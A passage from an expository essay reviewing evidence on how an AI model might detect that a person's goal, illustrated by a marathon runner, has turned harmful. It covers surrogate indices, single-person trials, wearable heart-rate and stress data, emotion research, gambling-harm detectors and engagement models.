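Comparing subgroups helps a little. In exploratory analyses, Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations among women aged 18 to 24, and by less than half as much in every other group. The improvement from leaving Facebook came mainly from people aged 35 and over. But the 0.111 figure is an average over thousands of young women, so it doesn't show how leaving Instagram affected any one of them.

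Researchers have also tried to estimate associations separately for each person. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, reports on a study by Amber van der Wal and colleagues, who sent 479 Dutch teenagers a questionnaire every day for 100 days about their social media use, wellbeing, self-esteem and closeness to friends. For almost 60 percent, greater use was associated with worse scores on at least two of the three outcomes and better scores on none. For another 13.6 percent, it was associated with a better score on one outcome and a worse score on another. TikTok and YouTube use was generally associated with worse outcomes, whereas WhatsApp and Snapchat use was more often associated with no change or better outcomes.

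These are still associations, and a teenager may scroll more because they feel low. They are also imprecise, since a correlation estimated from 100 days has a standard error of about 0.1 even if the days are independent. Some of the apparent differences between teenagers may therefore be due to chance. Age, gender and having a clear sense of oneself did not reliably predict who fell into which group. An assistant advising one of these teenagers could learn little from the average or from these traits, and would need a lot of data on that teenager to do better.

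### Predicting the long run from early measures

One way to shorten the wait is to predict the long-run outcome from measures available early on. Athey, Chetty and colleagues set out a method for doing this in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Let Y be the long-run outcome, S a set of early measures and X what is known about people beforehand. From people whose long-run outcomes are already known, researchers estimate

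h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average long-run outcome for people with those early measures and that background. They then run a short experiment, in which W is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for the others, and estimate its long-run effect as

E[h(S, X) | W = 1] − E[h(S, X) | W = 0].

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment data from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

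The main assumption is that the treatment affects Y only through S, so once S and X are known, also knowing whether someone had the treatment would not improve the prediction of Y. The relation between early and late measures must also be the same in both sets of people. Dread in the eighth week may predict a miserable year for most people but very little for someone at the hardest point of a marathon plan.

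Suppose records of past runners show that each extra evening a week with friends, measured after eight weeks, goes with 0.3 points more life satisfaction two years later, and each extra sick day a month goes with 0.2 points less. A short trial then finds that running 115 km a week instead of 90 reduces people's time with friends by half an evening a week and adds one sick day a month. The index predicts a loss of 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 points. If the mileage also wears out their hips in a way that neither measure picks up at eight weeks, and this later lowers their life satisfaction by another 0.5 points, the index misses more than half of the harm.

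Research on chatbots suggests which early measures to avoid. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which talking to a chatbot reduced students' negative mood, but only those who had texted another student were less lonely at the end. In the French trial, a forecast based on how pleasant people found their conversations would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Time with friends or dinners eaten alone might have been better early measures, since chatbot use could plausibly lead to loneliness by affecting them.

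For the runner, the index could cut a two-year wait to two months, provided that someone had already followed enough similar runners for two years. But it would still give her an average. It could predict her future from her sick days and evenings out, but to estimate how the extra running was affecting her, the assistant would also have to know how many of each she would have had at 90 km.

### A trial with one person

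A single-person trial can provide that missing comparison by alternating weeks with and without the pursuit, preferably in random order. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* describes a group trial with a similar pattern, in which researchers repeatedly introduced and withdrew a companion robot among 103 nursing-home residents. By week 16, the residents' symptoms were causing their caregivers less distress, and by week 24, after a withdrawal, the symptoms had re-emerged. A drift back to the average could explain the improvement but is unlikely to explain the relapse.

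Software could run much of the trial when the pursuit takes place on a screen. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services and recorded whether participants kept to the rules. Someone who wondered how an AI companion was affecting them could agree to let an assistant block it in randomly chosen weeks and record whether they stayed off it.

The difficulty is the number of weeks. If weekly scores vary with a standard deviation of σ, and there are n independent weeks of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

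σ√(1/n + 1/n) = σ√(2/n).

The table is based on an assumed σ of 1 point on a ten-point scale. Its last column gives the true difference the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting.

| Weeks of each kind | Total weeks | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 8 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.35 | 1.0 |

Halving the error takes four times as long. A loss of one point in a typical week would matter a great deal to the runner, but she would need 32 weeks to detect it reliably. If she began in May, when her mileage passed 90 km, she would finish in December, two months after the race. An eight-week trial would finish in early July, while she could still change her plan, but it would probably miss a loss of one point. Starting in January wouldn't help, because the first four months of data would come from a training load that was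 still doing her good.

She also couldn't stop running every other week without ruining her preparation. Alternating between 115 km and 90 km would be more practical, and it would test the extra mileage, which is the part in doubt. But fatigue from a heavy week carries over into the light one, so the difference between them would look smaller than it is. She could use two-week blocks and ignore the first week of each, but the test would then take 64 weeks instead of 32. She would also always know which kind of week she was in, so her expectations could affect her ratings.

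Single-person trials work best for effects that come and go quickly, such as poor sleep or irritability. They can give false reassurance about harm that builds up. A hip that has been wearing out since May hurts about as much in light weeks as in heavy ones, and a sister who has given up inviting her to breakfast won't start again after one lighter week of 90 km. In both cases the trial would show no difference, even if running had caused all of the harm.

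Some outcomes would give her an earlier warning. Suppose she used to fall ill three times a year and has been ill every month since May. At her old rate, the chance of three or more illnesses in three months is only about 4 percent, so by August the assistant could be fairly confident that her health had worsened. It would not know whether running was the cause, but a month or two at 90 km would provide some evidence without harming her race preparation much. No comparable test exists for her hip. If the assistant waits until she limps, easing off may no longer repair the damage.

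## Physiological markers

The runner's watch takes readings day and night, so it might detect strain long before she limps, without interrupting her with questions. But her pulse doesn't directly show whether the marathon is harming her. The assistant has to infer her bodily state from the sensor readings, her feelings from her bodily state, and any harm from her feelings.

Each step in inferring harm from a physiological reading loses information. In a hypothetical example, a sensor reading correlates at 0.9 with the true state of a person's heart, which correlates at 0.2 with how distressed she feels, and that distress correlates at 0.5 with harm. If each step depends only on the one before, the correlation between the reading and harm is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09, and a perfect sensor would raise it only to 0.10. When the harm is itself bodily, such as lost sleep, the middle step from heart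 to distress isn't needed.

### What the sensors measure

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A watch uses light to detect changes in blood volume in small vessels and infers heartbeats from them. The watch is more convenient, but movement disrupts its readings more easily. Both devices give the intervals between beats. A common measure of heart rate variability is RMSSD, the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. If four intervals last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 50, and the RMSSD is √(8,600/3), or about 54 milliseconds.

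These intervals reflect the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, breathing and sweating without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch dominates at rest. A high RMSSD mostly reflects parasympathetic activity, so makers of wearable devices tend to treat a low RMSSD as a sign of strain.

Skin conductance is how easily a small electric current passes through the skin. It rises with sweating, which the sympathetic nervous system controls. Pupils widen when people are emotionally aroused, but they also respond strongly to light.

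Cortisol, a stress hormone, belongs to a slower system that can stay active for up to 90 minutes after a stressful event. Measuring it takes a blood or saliva sample, so a watch can't track it continuously. Martinez (2022) points out in *Alignment Between Heart Rate Variability From Fitness Trackers and Perceived Stress* that long-term strain, such as caring for someone with dementia, may keep cortisol high without much sympathetic activity. Heart readings could therefore miss the slow strain that a desire reversal might cause.

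Watches estimate sleep from movement and heart rate. Siepe and colleagues note that Garmin watches may overestimate how long people sleep, compared with laboratory recordings.

### Excitement and distress

Psychologists often describe feelings by their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and their arousal, which is how calm or stirred up the person is. Excitement and distress have opposite valence but are both high in arousal. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, the psychologist Eiko Fried explains that a faster heartbeat could mean that someone is afraid, excited, stressed or sexually aroused. The runner's heart may pound both on the start line of a race she has looked forward to all year and on a morning when she dreads her intervals.

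Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, tested how well several bodily measures track emotional valence and arousal. They showed 56 emotional pictures to 51 people, who rated each from extremely negative to extremely positive and from very calm to very agitated. Pupils widened with reported arousal, though the picture's brightness had a stronger effect. Skin conductance also rose with arousal, but skin conductance and pupil size did not predict each other.

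Heart rate gave some information about how good or bad people felt. It slowed more when they felt worse, so an alarm triggered by a racing heart would have missed this response. The patterns also differed between people, and some participants showed the opposite of the group's average. Much of the variation that the bodily measures shared was almost unrelated to what people said they felt.

### Stress, tiredness and sleep in daily life

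In laboratories, heart rate variability usually falls when researchers put people under stress. Martinez's study tested whether it tracks stress in ordinary life. For eight weeks, 657 office workers in the United States wore a Garmin band and answered a daily question about their current stress, which gave 14,695 answers with matching heart data. Martinez calculated heart rate variability over periods from five minutes to 24 hours. On average, it explained about 1 percent of the variation in reported stress. The best period, from eight in the morning to six in the evening, explained 2.2 percent, or a correlation of roughly 0.15. For equal numbers of stressed and unstressed moments with bell-shaped scores, that implies an AUC of about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

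Focusing on the most stressful part of each day, which the earlier readings might have missed, didn't help. A year later, 327 of the same people wore the band for another week and reported when that part of each day began and ended. Heart rate variability during those hours explained 1.5 percent of the variation in how stressful people found them, compared with 2.3 percent for readings from the whole working day.

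In the first study, three of the four heart measures that predicted stress moved in the same direction when people reported more positive feelings, so a change in one of these measures may not show whether a feeling is good or bad. Only 5 percent of the answers described a lot or a great deal of stress, so the study provides less evidence about severe strain.

Siepe and colleagues followed students in the Netherlands for three months. Each wore a Garmin watch and received up to 352 short surveys. The analyses covered 781 students for tiredness, 730 for stress and 709 for sleep. The table shows the average change in the watch's reading when a student's own answer rose by one point on a seven-point scale. It also shows the standard deviation of that change between students, and the average link in standardised units, where 0 is no link and 1 is a perfect one.

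| Student's answer | Watch reading | Change per point | Spread between students | Standardised link |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slept well | Hours of sleep | +0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Tired now | "Body battery", 0 to 100 | −1.55 | 1.62 | −0.082 |
| Stressed now | Stress score, 0 to 100 | +0.49 | 1.29 | 0.026 |

If a student's reported stress went from the lowest to the highest level, the watch's stress score would rise by only 3 points on average. Between morning and evening, the score rose by about 23 points even when reported stress stayed the same. If the links follow a bell curve across students, as the model assumes, the score fell as reported stress rose for about 35 percent of students. The link was the opposite of what was expected for about 17 percent of students for tiredness and 6 percent for sleep.

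The link between the students' ratings and the watch data was strongest for sleep, but at 0.26 it was still modest. The students rated how well they had slept, whereas the watch measured how long they had slept, and sleep quality can be poor even over nine hours.

Part of the mismatch for stress may come from Garmin's formula, which the company has not fully published. More than half of the scores were 25 or lower, with an odd cut-off at exactly 25, the top of the range that Garmin labels as rest. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the cut-off keeps Garmin from telling people too often that they are stressed. The students' answers were also limited, since they came from a single question and most were low, partly because the study excluded students with moderate or severe depression.

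Even with a watch, the typical student was missing 42 percent of the stress readings and 46 percent of the sleep readings, compared with about a third of the survey answers. Garmin also gives no stress score during exercise, so the runner's watch would have none for her runs.

### Newer devices and models

Newer studies have not clearly improved on these results. Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, gave 60 people restful and stressful tasks in a laboratory. Garmin's stress score differed between the two kinds of task, but it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they felt, and heart rate alone did better.

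In *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) followed 39 adults who wore a Whoop band for three months. The participants' average overnight heart rate variability was 63.5 milliseconds when they reported stress and 63.1 when they did not, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A shorter study suggests the opposite. In *Associations Between Daily Heart Rate Variability and Self-Reported Wellness* (Hannon, O'Hagan and colleagues, 2025), 41 adults recorded their heartbeats with a chest sensor for five minutes each morning over 14 days. Higher heart rate variability was associated with less stress, less fatigue and better sleep, though the estimate for stress was imprecise. Measuring everyone in the same way every morning may have removed much of the noise that a watch picks up. The runner could do the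 same, but she would have to remember to take each reading instead of having it collected automatically.

Combining several measures may also help. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation* (2026) reviews two models of chronic stress. One used skin conductance and movement to estimate whether stress had risen or fallen in 168 office workers, and was right 69 percent of the time. The other reached 79 percent in 140 healthy women, but it used activity, sleep and smoking status as well as heart rate, so it is hard to tell how much the heart readings contributed. They may have contributed little, since Ahmed and colleagues' algorithm discarded heart rate when it selected measurements for predicting regret.

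### Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

A combination of measures might separate dread from excitement even if no single measure does. This would work if each emotion had its own bodily pattern, which researchers have disputed for more than a century.

In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) combined 202 laboratory studies to compare two views of emotion. On the "fingerprint" view, instances of anger share a bodily pattern that distinguishes them from fear or sadness, even if the pattern varies somewhat. On the "population" view, anger has no such pattern, because an angry person may shout, cry or freeze, and each of these makes different demands on the body. Emotions increased many of the bodily measures, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied considerably within the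 same emotion, and the method used to provoke it explained little of that variation.

Defenders of distinct patterns reply that most of these studies averaged readings over a whole task, which hid patterns lasting only a few seconds. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues, 2022) therefore analysed eight bodily measures second by second while 45 older adults watched five videos meant to provoke awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love. An algorithm that was not given the video labels found five recurring bodily states. When the researchers averaged the readings across people, each state occurred mainly during one video, with a sensitivity of 0.88.

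The match was much weaker in individuals. On average, people spent only 24 to 45 percent of each video in its matching state, compared with the 20 percent expected if all five states were equally common. The time they spent in it was also unrelated to how strongly they said they felt the emotion. Because each emotion had only one video, the states may reflect those particular videos rather than the emotions. Pasquini and colleagues ruled out differences in brightness, contrast and sound, but a plot that makes everyone hold their breath at the same moment could still produce a shared pattern.

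Later systems have also told a few emotions apart. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) describes a system that used ordinary, infrared and thermal images of people's faces to identify which of five kinds of video they were watching. It was right 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. *LLaMAC* (2025) reports 68.2 percent accuracy for five emotional states, though its sensors included electrodes that recorded brain activity. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* (2020) objects that such studies start with fixed categories and tend to choose the material that best separates them. Their success shows that the chosen videos affect people differently, but not that all instances of fear have something in common.

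Evidence from daily life favours the population view. In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) monitored people for about 14 days, eight hours a day, and prompted them whenever the time between heartbeats changed sharply while they were still. The 46 people in the analysis each had between three and eight recurring bodily patterns. The same pattern went with many different emotion words, and ratings of pleasantness within a pattern typically spanned 46 points on a 100-point scale. The analysis used only measures of the heart and circulation, so adding skin conductance might have separated the feelings better.

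For the runner, settling this dispute would solve only part of the problem, because even a watch that reliably detected fear would not show what she was afraid of. She might be afraid of failing at something she is right to want, or of another month of training she no longer wants to do.

### Bodily harm and changes of mind

Physiological markers might still be good at detecting harm to the body, even if they are poor at detecting a changed attitude to a goal. The PepsiCo-funded study by Ungaro and colleagues allows a rough check because participants answered yes-or-no questions about both their bodies and their feelings. The table gives average overnight heart rate variability in milliseconds.

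| Daily report | Yes | No | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drank alcohol | 54.5 | 66.2 | −11.7 |
| Felt sick or ill | 59.3 | 61.9 | −2.6 |
| Felt emotionally and mentally stable | 64.0 | 60.7 | +3.3 |
| Felt energised | 64.1 | 66.9 | −2.8 |
| Felt stressed | 63.5 | 63.1 | +0.4 |

Alcohol had by far the strongest association. But illness was associated with a slightly smaller difference than feeling emotionally unstable, so the bodily reports did not always show the larger difference. The analysis also pooled days from different people, so if those with naturally low variability drank more often, alcohol would appear to lower variability more than it does.

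Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which heart rate and Garmin stress scores stayed high for some time after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. A sensor can therefore detect a bodily reaction that the person hasn't noticed. This mismatch with self-reports can be useful for detecting bodily strain, although it is a weakness when measuring feelings.

Sleep is probably the most useful marker for the runner, because losing it is a harm in itself and the assistant can detect the loss without inferring her feelings. Suppose she starts getting up at five to train and loses an hour's sleep a night. Among the students in the Dutch study, nightly sleep had a standard deviation of about 1.5 hours. If her sleep varies as much and the nights are independent, the assistant would need about five weeks of data from before the change and five weeks from after it to have an 80 percent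 chance of detecting the loss. An overestimate by the watch would cancel out if it were the same every night, but not if the watch counted lying awake as sleep and she had started to lie awake worrying. The assistant would also have to rule out other causes, such as a new manager or a noisy neighbour.

A person may stop valuing a goal without any change in these readings. If the runner comes to care more about her choir than her race, her pulse and sleep may stay the same. The readings could even be falsely reassuring, because training may improve her fitness while damaging her friendships. None of these studies followed people as they stopped valuing a goal, so nobody knows how often such a change would show in the body.

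### Overtraining

Overtraining is the bodily harm most specific to the runner. Heart rate variability is an ambiguous sign of it. It usually falls under strain, but it can rise both in overreached athletes and in runners who are adapting well.

An assistant that treated any unusual change in variability as a warning would lose information by ignoring the direction of the change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that variability clearly falls in 40 percent of runners whose training has become harmful and rises in 20 percent, compared with 15 and 25 percent of other runners. A fall then has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, while a change in either direction has a ratio of only 1.5. If training has become harmful for 20 percent of the group, a fall raises the probability of harm to 40 percent, and a change in either direction raises it to 27 percent. The real numbers probably differ between athletes.

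Overtraining syndrome also appears too late to be an early sign of a reversal, because the runner's performance has already fallen by then. The assistant needs a marker that changes while her predicted time is still improving.

If heart rate variability were a marker of harmful training, plans that responded to it should work better than fixed plans. The evidence that Ungaro and colleagues summarise is mixed. In a study of twelve highly trained runners, those whose plans followed their heart rate variability improved their aerobic power substantially while training less. But a trial with six runners in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 1.6 standard deviations or more, so a large difference could easily be luck. A later meta-analysis found no statistically significant benefit for highly trained endurance athletes. In another study, performance improved when training was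 adjusted to athletes' daily reports of stress, so asking the runner how she feels may work as well.

The watch may be more useful for following her recovery, since recovery time is the most practical way to tell useful strain from harmful strain. After a hard block of training, the assistant could track her morning heart rate, its variability and her pace at a fixed heart rate through the easy week that follows. If all three returned to her usual range on schedule, the hard block was probably within her limits. If they were still outside that range after a second easy week, the assistant would have good reason to suggest a lighter plan, even if her predicted race time was still improving.

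This check would miss some injuries. In an interview study that Ungaro and colleagues cite, an exerciser noticed growing aches that had not changed the device's readiness score. The runner's hip could also get worse while her pulse recovered normally every time.

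## Patterns of behaviour

A runner's training log could show signs of harm that her pulse does not, such as six runs in a week after she had told the assistant that her hip hurt. Behavioural records like this require no effort from her, cover every day and don't depend on her noticing that something is wrong. Their weakness is that they show only what people did, and people do the same thing for different reasons.

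### Six traces

The table lists six traces that could mark a reversal, each with an example from the runner's records and an innocent explanation.

| Trace | In the runner's records | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Her weekly distance rises from 90 to 115 km | She is fitter, and the race is getting closer |
| Failed attempts to stop | She pauses her plan three times and resumes it within a day | Her sore calf felt better the next morning |
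| Deleting and reinstalling | She deletes her running app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Tuesday | She needed space on her phone for a trip |
| Asking for limits | She asks the assistant to cap her at 90 km a week | She plans carefully and always has |
| Neglect of other activities | Friday evenings with friends vanish from her calendar | Her friends are away in August |
| Persistence after losses | She enters another race two days after a bad one | It was a hot day, and one race proves little |

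The assistant can check some of these explanations by waiting. If her friends were away, the Friday evenings should return in September. It can check others only if it knows what she intended at the time. A pause because "I need to stop for a while" means something different from a pause for a sore calf, but the two look the same in the log. Asking her briefly why she is pausing when she presses the button would make the log much more useful.

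### How gambling detectors work

Online gambling is the most developed case. Operators log every bet and deposit, and several jurisdictions, including the UK, Germany and Ontario, require them to assess which customers are at risk. In *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2026) built detectors for a North American site that offers lotteries, casino games, bingo and sports betting.

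Auer and Griffiths began with customers who had answered the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions about topics such as guilt, borrowing and money trouble. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 8 or more counts as problem gambling. After they removed people who had finished the questions in under a minute, 1,611 customers remained, 13 percent of whom were problem gamblers.

For each customer, Auer and Griffiths summarised the previous 30 days of account data in measures such as deposits per session, money bet per day and session length. Repeated deposits within a session suggest that someone is chasing losses, or betting more to win back money already lost. They excluded the 648 people who played only the lottery because few of them had problems, so a model could have scored well just by learning to recognise lottery players. They trained five kinds of model on 80 percent of the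 other 963 customers and tested the models on the rest.

The best model, a simple logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.789. It flagged 52 percent of the problem gamblers in the test sample, but only 23 percent of the people it flagged were problem gamblers. Its overall accuracy of 67 percent implies that it also flagged about 30 percent of everyone else, for a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. If the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a model with that AUC could flag the same share of problem gamblers and only about 14 percent of the others, for a ratio of 3.7. The test sample contained only about 190 people, so chance may explain some of the difference.

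About 54 percent of the 1,611 customers also said in the questionnaire that they had at least sometimes gone back to win back lost money, a supposed warning sign known as chasing losses. Even if every problem gambler had done so, the likelihood ratio of this sign would be at most 2.1, because nearly half of the other customers had done it too.

Other studies report similar accuracy. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* cites AUCs of 0.73 and 0.67 for two models of online casino players. Auer and Griffiths describe a Canadian study of 9,145 people with an AUC of 0.84, but suspect that including inactive customers raised the figure. People needed only one bet in the previous year to be included, and someone who has hardly gambled for months is easy to distinguish from someone in trouble.

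*Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked survey answers from 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites to their account data. Thirty days of data worked about as well as six months for predicting problem gambling. According to the University of Sydney's summary of the study, the AUC was 0.752 with account data alone and 0.850 with two survey questions added, which asked how many betting accounts people held and how satisfied they were with their gambling. Between 33 and 50 percent of the customers the models flagged were high-risk. The summary recommends using the results to offer support, not to label anyone a problem gambler.

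Most of the improvement came from the question about satisfaction, which is encouraging because an assistant can ask it too. But people answered it in the same survey as the questions about gambling problems, which may exaggerate the link between the answers, as it may have in Ahmed and colleagues' study of regret.

These detectors also compare customers with each other, whereas a reversal is a change in one person. Age was among the most predictive variables in the Australian study. It may help an operator decide whom to check on, but an AI system can't tell from the runner's age whether her training became harmful in May. A model could reach an AUC of 0.75 by identifying the kind of customer who tends to have problems, without detecting when the problems began.

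Harm may be especially hard to detect early. Auer and Griffiths summarise a French study of poker players and sports and horse-racing bettors, in which a model correctly classified 84 percent of people with no gambling problem and 85 percent of those with a serious one, but only 24 percent of low-risk and 12 percent of moderate-risk gamblers. Someone whose pursuit of a desire has only just become harmful would probably resemble the low-risk and moderate-risk groups.

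### Learning from self-exclusion

A detector also depends on its labels, which mark the people it learns from as harmed or unharmed. Questionnaires are one source, but few customers answer them, and those who don't recognise a problem may not report one. Many detectors therefore learn from self-exclusion, in which a gambler asks an operator to block their account for a fixed period. The operator already knows which customers have done this and when.

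In *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling*, Catania, who worked for the gambling company Kindred, and Griffiths (2021) tested how well self-exclusion works as a label for harm. They examined 7,732 customers of the betting site Unibet who had excluded themselves for six months. About 19 percent had gambled on the site for less than 24 hours, and half had registered less than a week before excluding themselves. Some of these people may have had serious problems elsewhere, opened a new account and then changed their minds. But one day of bets gives a model little information about how harm develops.

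Self-exclusion as a label also misses many problem gamblers. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* reports that most people who exclude themselves are heavy gamblers and probably problem gamblers, but that few of those who could benefit use the option. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 customers have a gambling problem, and that 20 of them and 18 of the other 900 exclude themselves. A detector that predicted self-exclusion perfectly would have an AUC of 1 when measured against that label, but it would find only 20 of the 100 problem gamblers, and 18 of the 38 people it flagged would not have a gambling problem.

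An operator may also mistake a gambler's move to another site for recovery. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year, 9 percent of whom had excluded themselves at some point. Earlier surveys had found that many people get around their own exclusion, typically on sites outside the national system. The runner could likewise avoid being tracked by leaving her watch at home.

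Sándor and Bakó (2024), in *Unmasking Risky Habits*, label customers with an algorithm that finds patterns in the data, rather than by self-exclusion, and then train a second model to predict those labels. This gives every customer a label, but an unusual pattern of gambling is not necessarily harmful. None of these methods removes the underlying difficulty. According to *Online Gambling Detection Systems* (2026), researchers have judged harm detectors against stand-ins for harm, not clinical diagnoses.

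### Bank records and later harm

Bank records cover much more of a person's life than a gambling account does. *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes* (Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, 2021) uses anonymous data from Lloyds Banking Group, the UK's largest retail bank. Its three samples were 102,195 customers active throughout 2018, about 6.5 million customers followed from 2013 to 2019, and 101,151 customers active in every month from 2012 to 2018.

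In the first sample, 43 percent of people made at least one electronic gambling payment during the year. Half of them spent £125 or less, but the top tenth spent more than £1,800. Muggleton and colleagues calculated the share of each person's monthly spending that went on gambling and compared it with what happened the following month, adjusting for age, gender and income.

When the share of people's spending that went to gambling was 10 percentage points higher, they were 97.5 percent more likely to miss a mortgage payment. They were also 51.5 percent more likely to take out a payday loan, a rise from 0.97 to 1.47 percent. They spent 9 percent less on social activities, and they spent money between one and five in the morning on 11.5 percent more nights. Their bank could see signs of debt, lost sleep and neglected friendships that a gambling site could not. But about 98.5 percent of people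 at the higher level of gambling took out no payday loan, so any one of these signs would miss most cases.

In the second sample, people who gambled more in 2013 were more likely to become unemployed or start claiming disability payments over the next five and a half years. Mortality was also higher among the heaviest gamblers. For 44-year-old women who gambled 30 percent of their income, the estimated risk of dying within five years was 69 in 10,000, compared with 50 in 10,000 for those who did not gamble.

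These figures don't show how much of the harm was caused by gambling, since people in financial trouble may gamble to try to escape it. Measuring outcomes a month later helps only a little, because people who gamble heavily in one month have usually done so for some time. The bank also couldn't see cash bets.

Muggleton and colleagues' third sample suggests that escalation is a less useful warning than it seems. The sample consisted of 2,168 people who spent more than 10 percent of their money on gambling in the second quarter of 2015. About half had already been gambling heavily three years earlier, and only 6.9 percent had not been gambling at all six months before. A detector that looked for a sudden rise would catch some fast and dangerous changes but miss anyone whose gambling was already heavy when the records began.

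### More engagement, less value

Gambling records include losses, but many other online services record mainly time and clicks. Their designers tend to assume that people use a service more because they value it more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this assumption can hurt users even when a platform's only goal is to make them happy.

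In one model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of one person, who views items such as posts or videos one after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Viewing an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could have been doing.

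The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the impulsive self adds another p/(1 − p), which bring no value and still cost W each. So

average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self never opens the service. In the table, v stays at 2, W at 1 and q at 0.8, and only p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", increases.

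| p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, people view more of it but benefit less. At p = 0.9, a visit would last 14 items and have a net value of −4, so people stay away. A platform that measured only visit length would appear to be improving steadily until its users suddenly left.

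The system can't tell from the number of items viewed whether people are worse off, because the number could rise by the same amount if the content had improved. With p at 0 and q at 0.875, people also view 8 items, but the net value is 8 instead of 2. Moreishness isn't always bad either, because content that is hard to put down may also be worth more. If v rises by 0.8p in the example, the net value is 6 at p = 0.5, compared with 5 at p = 0.

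Within a visit, continuing becomes harmful once the reflective self has had enough. At p = 0.75, the person gains 5 from the first five items on average and loses 3 on the next three, so they are still better off than if they had not opened the service.

The model rests on two favourable assumptions: the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, and people correctly predict how much they will overdo it. Someone who underestimated their impulsiveness could keep opening the service at p = 0.9 and lose 4 each time.

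More detailed records may help. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that writing a long comment or making a purchase is a clearer sign of what someone wants than passive scrolling. For the runner, asking a thoughtful question about her hip might be a better sign of value than checking her predicted finishing time twenty times a day.

### Coming back after a break

If time spent is a poor guide to value, whether people come back might be a better one. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that an impulse to return fades quickly, while a worthwhile visit makes people more likely to return for much longer. In their model, the rate at which someone opens a service at time t is

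λ(t) = μ + Σ (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)).

Here μ is the person's basic rate of visiting, the sum covers all their past visits, and s is the time since each visit. The first term in the brackets is the effect of impulse, and the second is the effect of value. The a terms depend on what the person saw during the visit, and the β terms set how fast each effect fades. In most of the paper's simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. After one unit of time, the effect of impulse has fallen to about 2 percent of its initial strength and the effect of value to 37 percent. People who return after a long gap are therefore more likely to have found the earlier visit worthwhile.

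Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits can separate the two effects. But they tested this only on simulated users, and one test used about a million visits by a single user. Someone who opened an app 50 times a day would take 56 years to make that many visits. Fewer might be enough, but the runner trains only about once a day.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that impulse fades fast. When Agarwal and colleagues gave both effects the same rate of decay, the method could no longer distinguish them. They also leave long-term addiction out of the model. Yet Robinson and Berridge describe how drug cues can trigger wanting for years, and a habit can bring someone back every evening without any benefit. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* cites research in which online gamblers who came back after excluding themselves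 spent as much as they had before. An algorithm that treated their return as a sign of value would misjudge people who had tried to stop.

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the users who keep returning to a service could even be the ones it harms. In its simulation, when the recommender maximised engagement, users who found most content addictive usually settled into compulsive use, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. The researchers built these tendencies into the simulated users, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

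The runner's return after two weeks off with a sore hip would be better evidence that she wants to run if she had to choose it. Instead of sending her a workout on the fifteenth morning, the assistant could leave her plan switched off and ask whether she wants it back. She might still say yes immediately because of a strong urge, so the assistant should also ask what she missed about running.

### Asking for limits

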